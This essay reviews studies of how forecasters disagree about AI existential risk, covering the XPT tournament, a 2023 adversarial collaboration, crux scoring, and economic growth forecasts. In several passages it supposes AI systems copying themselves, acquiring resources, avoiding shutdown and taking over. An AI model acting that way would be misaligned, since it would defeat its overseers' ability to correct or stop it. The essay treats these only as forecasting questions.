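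The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters and the rest were domain experts, from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks. They estimated the chances of disasters from AI, disease, nuclear war and other causes by dates from a few years away to the end of the century. Over several stages they worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and tried to persuade others. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading people.

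Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster for accuracy, so for long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers.

The two main kinds of disaster were catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), doubts that anything in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades.

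These are the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| AI-caused event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. The relative gap between the two groups was therefore smaller for later dates.

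Part of the gap between experts and superforecasters had little to do with AI. Experts gave higher estimates for every cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and disease. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for other risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This would make sense if some people are generally more inclined than others to expect disasters. But the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, 4% against 2.13%, though they thought AI about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction.

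Differences over timelines did not explain all of the disagreement. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadruples, to a little over 1.5%, on the assumption that AGI or transformative AI arrives by 2070. That is still only about half of the experts' estimate without that assumption.

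Four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when they would not soon be embarrassed by the right answer. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

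This is suggestive, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People may also misjudge others' views because of whom they spend time with. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote afterwards that long exposure to the forum LessWrong had made it easy to forget that smart people thought recent AI advances were mostly hype. The explanation also applies more to the worried side than to the sceptical one, although neither side changed its view.

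The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. This is little evidence that the sceptics are right, because a forecaster whose own view is near the middle of the crowd can predict others well by assuming that they think the same way. Short-range accuracy doesn't settle the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well over 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. On four AI benchmarks, however, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

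### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Many readers suspected the participants hadn't engaged enough. Alexander thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wasn't long enough for even a smart person to absorb the arguments about AI. Others complained that team discussions had dwindled, or that few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

The institute responded with a smaller and more intense project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. It ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version, published in *Risk Analysis*.

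The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had suggested many of the concerned participants.

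The sceptics prepared by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

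| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, or by a fifth. The ratio of their median odds fell from 333 to 208, which narrowed the gap in log-odds by only about 8%. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side.

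Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments accounted for little of the change. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public were beginning to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that people survive, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

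Someone could expect AI to cause an enormous disaster and still think a few people would survive, so the organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%. That ratio of about thirty to one is smaller than the one for extinction, but disagreement over whether a few people would survive is far too small a factor to explain it.

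Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: too little engagement or understanding, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two camps' lists matched well. Concerned participants could give the sceptics' arguments that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that most of the arguments for concern lack empirical support. Sceptics could give the concerned camp's arguments that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is technically difficult, that progress has been faster than forecasters predicted, and that competition discourages caution.

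The sceptics were much more likely than the concerned participants to say that a good argument for concern is that even an unlikely danger deserves precautions when the stakes are this high. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. The concerned participants seldom made this argument, presumably because they didn't think the danger unlikely.

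Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement in their summary, and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, because people can list an opponent's arguments without understanding them well, and some participants did feel misunderstood. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Still, if the sceptics only needed more exposure to the arguments, 80 hours of it should have had a visible effect.

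*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), however, reports that the surveyed AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about the subject may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about it. The 2023 sceptics show that people can know the arguments well and stay unconvinced.

### How to score a crux

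If the camps disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, waiting to see what happened would settle the matter. So participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. They turned the best 33 into forecasting questions that each participant spent about ten minutes on, and four into questions that took about an hour.

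For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and what probability they would give to catastrophe if it happened. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so the organisers could then calculate what each participant's estimate would be if the event didn't happen.

Suppose a concerned participant puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, thinks some event is 20% likely, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened. They must then raise it to 29.7% if the event doesn't happen, since 20% of 6.2 plus 80% of 29.7 is 25. Whether the event will happen sounds like an excellent crux, because one answer would cut the person's estimate by three quarters.

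The score, called the value of information, is lower than that suggests. It measures how much uncertainty the answer should remove on average. The standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is its entropy, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 10, the entropy is 0.244 at a credence of 25%, 0.101 at 6.2%, and 0.264 at 29.7%. Weighting the last two by their probabilities, 20% and 80%, gives an expected entropy of 0.232, so the question removes on average about 0.013 of the original 0.244, or roughly 5%. The reduction is small because the large drop in credence is unlikely, and in the likelier case the person ends up slightly less certain than before. Being told whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.244, and Rosenberg and colleagues express the value of every crux as a percentage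 of that maximum.

This example was typical of participants' best cruxes. Half of the concerned participants had no question worth more than 5.3% of the maximum to them, and half of the sceptics had none worth more than 9.5%.

The answers to some questions that people often argue about would not have changed the view of the median member of either camp. Two examples are whether the US economy grows by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government requires testing of AI systems before release. In some cases, the wording of the question may be the reason. Both camps thought it important whether AI systems with very different aims would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down, but four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this would not have changed either median member's view. One participant expected such papers to be easy to produce.

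### Why the best crux closed only 5% of the gap

A crux can inform both camps without bringing their views closer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated how much answering each question would narrow or widen the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

The best question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". In the middle-ranked pair, a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%.

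| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the probability of a positive finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. Weighting by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the researchers' own logarithmic scoring, answering the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement, which they translate into 1.2 points.

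The pair would move further apart if the evaluators found something alarming, and closer together only if they didn't, because Yael would then become a little less worried. Much of the expected convergence between the medians also comes from a negative finding. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. A negative finding would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 22.8%.

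People can expect the answers to such questions to change their forecasts only so much. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because the average of their possible later forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. Sceptics at this level should therefore think it very likely that they will remain sceptics.

A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose Alice puts AI extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they agree that it would be 90% likely if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% likely if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they would agree almost completely. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that this crux would have over 99% of the maximum value. The real camps disagreed both about whether the events would happen and about what they would mean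 for the risk of extinction.

Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. In the pair-by-pair scoring, the median pair should expect to disagree more after learning whether such growth would happen.

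The camps also wanted different evidence, and what would settle one camp's main doubts would often do little for the other. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, such as whether researchers find a solution that works in theory. A theoretical solution would lower the median concerned participant's forecast to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The sceptics were more interested in demonstrations of harm, such as an AI swinging an election on its own initiative, and in whether technology that could kill everyone will exist at all.

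### Waiting for one's own side to change its mind

For each camp, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. The median sceptic thought this 5% likely, and would raise their own risk estimate to 1% if it happened and lower it to 0.02% if it didn't.

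For the concerned camp, the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates of catastrophe had halved. The median concerned participant thought this 20% likely, and would lower their own estimate of catastrophe to 6% if it happened and raise it to about 32% if it didn't.

Almost none of this applied to the other camp. Whether the alignment researchers changed their minds was worth 2.4% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates. Learning the answer would therefore be expected to widen the gap between the camps. Riley, a concerned participant with an estimate of 30%, would rise to about 34% in the likelier case that the researchers stay worried,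 while the sceptic paired with Riley would not change their estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably reasoned that if people whose judgement they trusted had changed their minds, those people must have seen something that would convince them too, rather than planning to follow the crowd. Aumann's Bayesians treat each other's credences in the same way, but these participants did so mainly within their own camp, which could help explain why discussion between the camps achieved so little.

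### Closer together over a thousand years

Both camps thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed less about risk in the distant future than in this century. For a wider group of bad outcomes over the next thousand years (extinction, a halving of the population, or a collapse in human well-being), the median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

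| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, although their median for the whole millennium was 30%. Medians of separate answers don't have to add up, so the two figures match only approximately.

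It also hides a difference in what the camps feared. The concerned camp gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction before 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance that human misuse of AI would cause a collapse in well-being, at 4% against 2%. So the two camps' similar totals were made up of different mixes of outcomes. For anyone deciding what to do in the next few decades, the relevant figures are 7.6% and 35%, which are still far apart.

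The camps' timelines differed most on the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future. The median was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics did expect very capable AI this century, but thought displacement would take much longer. Some expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, as with self-driving cars, or thought that physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones. The sceptics' median probability that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned.

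One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the question about displacement hard to interpret. It is unclear whether the question covers a world where people take advice from AI systems that truly represent their interests, or one where people gradually merge with AI. Some sceptics expected a merger, so different readings of the question may explain part of the 405-year gap, though it would be surprising if they explained most of it.

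### Different ideas of what is normal

The two camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that humanity would go on living safely beside something much smarter than itself, given how bad the arrival of humans had been for large mammals on most continents.

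A concerned participant called Teshi described how a person's default assumption affects the calculation. Sceptics asked what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied the probabilities. If five things must all go wrong and each is 30% likely, the chance of extinction is about 0.2%. Concerned participants asked what would have to go right. If five things must all go right and each is 80% likely, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. Neither calculation requires a strange view about any single step. The result depends largely on which outcome a person takes as the default, and neither default came from the discussions about AI. The sceptics were also warier of theoretical arguments with many steps.

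This is the most interesting of the four explanations and the one with the weakest support. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from what people wrote and said. They didn't measure anyone's worldview or test whether a person's worldview predicts their estimates on other subjects. They noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, and wondered whether personality plays a part, but they had no data on personality.

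### How much 22 people can show

The participants were far from a random sample of people who disagree about AI. The organisers picked sceptics who had put extinction below 1% in the tournament, so these 11 had already spent months on the subject without becoming worried, and anyone the tournament had persuaded was ineligible. The concerned participants came largely through a funder and a community with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The organisers deliberately left out people in the middle, who might be the easiest to persuade.

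The project shows that informed people can talk for two months and remain far apart, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens. No sceptic finished above 2%, but even if 24% of such sceptics were open to persuasion, a random group of 11 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The project also had no comparison group. People selected for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again later, even without any discussion, so the drop from 25% to 20% might have happened anyway.

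The findings about cruxes are less reliable than the headline medians. Few questions ranked reliably above the others once the researchers allowed for chance. One question was how participants' estimates would change if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said they would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer to a version of the same question was 17%, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People's predictions of their own reactions also proved unreliable. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new policies to affect their estimates much, but several later lowered them because politicians were paying attention.

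### An audience hears the case for the first time

A very different audience did change its views. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, one of the five researchers in the concerned camp's best crux, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered identical anonymous surveys before and after the event.

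Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer as before.

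| How much people had heard about the arguments | Number | Raised | Lowered | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern is what one would expect if arguments mainly persuade people who haven't heard them before. A talk gives newcomers new evidence, but experts have already taken its arguments into account. The 2023 participants were much more like the experts in this respect, and the sceptics among them had also been through the tournament. The two self-described experts who lowered their estimates are too few to support a conclusion.

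But the newcomers may have raised their estimates because of whom they heard rather than because the arguments were sound, and an equally able speaker on the other side might have lowered them. Kestin and Soares also found that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident in them. They take this as a sign of real updating, but a one-sided event could produce the same effect. People had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their starting median of about 50% was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The surveys were taken immediately before and after the event, so we can't tell from them whether the change lasted. They also rely on people's own descriptions of how much they knew.

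### Scientists who worked with their opponents

Adversarial collaborations are older than the AI debate and come mostly from psychology and economics. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people involved in 18 such projects and heard back from 29 people in 13 of them. Nearly all had been adversaries, and three had been arbiters. Few abandoned their original theory, and one participant said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The usual result was a more detailed view of when each side was right.

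Views probably shift less than this in disputes generally. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, and nobody who had given up on one replied. People who agree to work with an opponent and see the project through are likely to be more open-minded than most. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of whether their views had shifted.

These scholars could settle disagreements through experiments, which the AI forecasters could not do. They designed the experiments together, agreed beforehand on what would count as a fair test, and then had to face the same results. One team found that a decision in its own analysis had partly caused the conflict with its rivals' model. The participants in the 2023 project had only each other's reasons, which most of them already knew, and a list of questions that would mostly resolve in 2030.

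## Where the remaining disagreement lies

In 2023 the two camps agreed that AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically useful work by 2100, yet their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. Their disagreement therefore can't have been mainly about how capable AI will be by then. Other disputes, such as those about economic growth or the next ten years, might still be about capabilities. Several later studies help show whether people disagree most about capabilities, the economy, catastrophe or timing.

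### The case that people disagree about the AI

Growth forecasts show the disagreement clearly because economists have to put numbers on their assumptions. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 estimates from 2023 to 2025 of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest estimates at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

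Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who proved the result on fragile agreement described earlier, gives the lowest figure. He estimated that 20% of tasks in the US economy are exposed to AI and that 23% of those will be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Assuming that AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by an average of 27%, he calculated that productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times as much.

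The highest figures come from models in which machines take over most or all work. Korinek and Suh assume AI can do every task within 20 years, and in their model the economy then grows 18% a year while wages fall about 85%. The 30% comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI in which society invests enormous sums in computing power. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

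Cunningham concludes from comparisons like these that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, most forecasters would give similar growth figures if they agreed about how fast AI will improve. The list supports this up to a point, since Acemoglu and Korinek both treat the economy as a collection of tasks and differ mostly over how many of them machines will take on. But some of the inputs are hard to classify as claims about AI or claims about the economy. Acemoglu's 23% might be too low because AI will become cheaper and better, which is a claim about AI, or because firms will reorganise faster than he thinks, which is a claim about the economy. A published growth figure doesn't show which of the two its author had in mind.

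### The same futures for everyone

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested Cunningham's claim by asking people to forecast the economy under the same assumptions about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average.

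Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
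- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at the task as people are today. Participants gave each scenario a probability, and then forecast the economy both overall and within each scenario. The economists' answers for the growth of US GDP were:

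| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Median growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Median growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The economists thought substantial progress likely, but even in the rapid scenario they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by mid-century. AI experts expected 5.3%, the public 4.5% and superforecasters 4.0%. These rates are high by ordinary standards, though none is close to 18% or 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out that the US last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. In the economists' rapid scenario, the economy in 2050 would be about 25% larger than in their overall forecast.

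In their written reasons, economists mostly said that AI would take time to raise productivity, as electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to do so. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts more often expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

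These answers are evidence against Cunningham's view that economists doubt explosive growth mainly because they doubt that AI will become capable enough. If that were the main reason, telling them to assume such AI should have moved their forecasts much further. However, the rapid scenario stops short of Korinek and Suh's assumption that AI can do everything, so some of the disagreement may still be about AI capabilities.

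### Dividing up the variance

Karger and colleagues then measured how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the spread of forecasts. They used variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Participants had given a low, a middle and a high forecast for growth, both overall and in the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's answers and worked out what that person must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They then pooled everyone's curves. To picture the pooled forecast, imagine picking a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then a forecaster, and then a growth figure from that forecaster's curve for that scenario. The variance of the figure has four parts:

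Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

Y is growth, R is whether progress is rapid, I is the forecaster, and E means the average. In order, the four parts are:

1. how unsure each forecaster is about growth even when they know the scenario;
2. how far forecasters differ about growth within the same scenario, which is disagreement about AI's effects;
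3. how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen;
4. how far forecasters differ in the probabilities they give the scenarios, which is disagreement about the pace of AI.

The study's appendix gives an example with two forecasters, here Alice and Bob again. Alice gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Bob gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Averaged over both scenarios, Alice expects 4.4% growth and Bob about 2.8%. They have similar views of what rapid progress would do but disagree about how likely it is. If both are unsure by about a percentage point either way, disagreement about pace makes up 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects 3%. Most of the rest is their own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. If real forecasters were like this, Cunningham would be right.

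The real forecasters were very different. The table's first column of figures combines the two parts that reflect people's own uncertainty, and the workforce rows concern the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Forecast | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth to 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Economists, growth to 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
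| AI experts, growth to 2050 | 68.4% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| Economists, workforce in 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, workforce in 2050 | 37.6% | 61.7% | 0.7% |

Most of the spread in the growth forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between confident forecasters. Where the economists did disagree about growth to 2030, their views on AI's economic effects mattered about fifty times as much as their views on how fast AI will progress.

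The reason is that the fourth part equals the variance in people's probabilities of rapid progress multiplied by the square of the extra growth the group expects rapid progress to bring. For Alice and Bob that extra growth is more than five percentage points, while for the economists it works out at about one. The middle half of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress ranged from 6.7% to 20%, but these differences hardly affect a growth forecast if rapid progress adds only one point. If the economists had expected it to add five points, the same differences would have contributed 25 times as much variance.

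The result is better evidence about economists than about the wider dispute, because most economists think that even very capable AI would change growth only modestly. Someone who expects rapid AI progress to bring 20% growth should care a great deal about whether that progress will happen.

The dates in the study may also make the pace of AI progress look less important than it is. The growth figure for 2030 is an average over 2025 to 2029, but the rapid scenario only requires the capabilities to exist by the end of 2030, so the economy would have little time to respond. For the 2050 figure, two economists could both assume rapid progress to 2030 but disagree about how much further AI will advance in the following twenty years, and the decomposition would count that as disagreement about effects.

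A related weakness is that two people may picture different things when they read the same scenario. For the rapid scenario, one might imagine AI that barely qualifies and another AI far beyond that. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because most of those whose written reasons departed from the scenario did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios may also distort the result, because economists disagreed strongly about which was more likely. But their median forecasts for the two were only 0.6 points apart for 2030, so the merging probably accounts for about two of the 16.1 percentage points in the table.

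The sample is harder to correct for, because only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey, and just two of the final 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists. The researchers also suggest that participants may have stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. They capped the pooled growth curves at 10%, although some experts forecast much more. The study may therefore be a poor guide to the views of people who expect explosive growth, even if it represents the economics profession reasonably well.

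### Nine months of events

LEAP, the standing panel described earlier, provides a different kind of evidence, because its members have answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they forecast where AI would stand on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. These are the average levels they expected:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
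| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because both groups moved up and the superforecasters moved further. The public hardly moved, and its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the level that each person thought most likely. In 2025 the most common choice among superforecasters was a "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards. By 2026, 43% of them chose a "technology of the century", the level of electricity, making it the most common choice.

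Nobody had organised a debate between the groups in those nine months, so the change most likely came from news about AI. People who see the same evidence and read it in roughly the same way should converge like this. Agreement was also much easier to reach here than between the camps of 2023, because the experts and superforecasters began only a third of a level apart and the question was about the size of AI's impact, which can be large whether or not AI is dangerous. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level, so the shift in the averages is the net result of many larger individual changes in both directions.

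LEAP also repeated a shorter version of the economic study in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original study, but the median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both. This fits Karger and colleagues' conclusion, though the two samples were different and answers about the scenarios need careful interpretation.

An early LEAP report misdescribed such answers, saying that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched the world best. The two numbers can be quite different. If a panelist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't, the right answer to the question is 26%. The institute corrected the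 wording in November 2025 after readers pointed out the error. This didn't fix the data, since at least one panelist had misread the question too, and nobody knows how many others did. The error doesn't affect the repeated question about AI's impact.

### Agreement until about 2029

Two widely read works from April 2025 have come to represent opposite ends of the debate. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up dramatically. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, much as electricity did.

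In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* team, attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both teams published in Asterisk, set out what they agreed on.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do so faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a fairly normal technology before strong AGI. They expect people to move to other tasks as AI takes over some, and total progress to speed up only moderately. Both also think that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

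The two sides agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore human experts on every test that the leading companies cited when they released their 2025 models, and that in 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. Both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team thought this only slightly more likely than not. Their shared policy proposals included independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems.

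The two sides' forecasts differ after 2029. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland, each two to four years later than their medians when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

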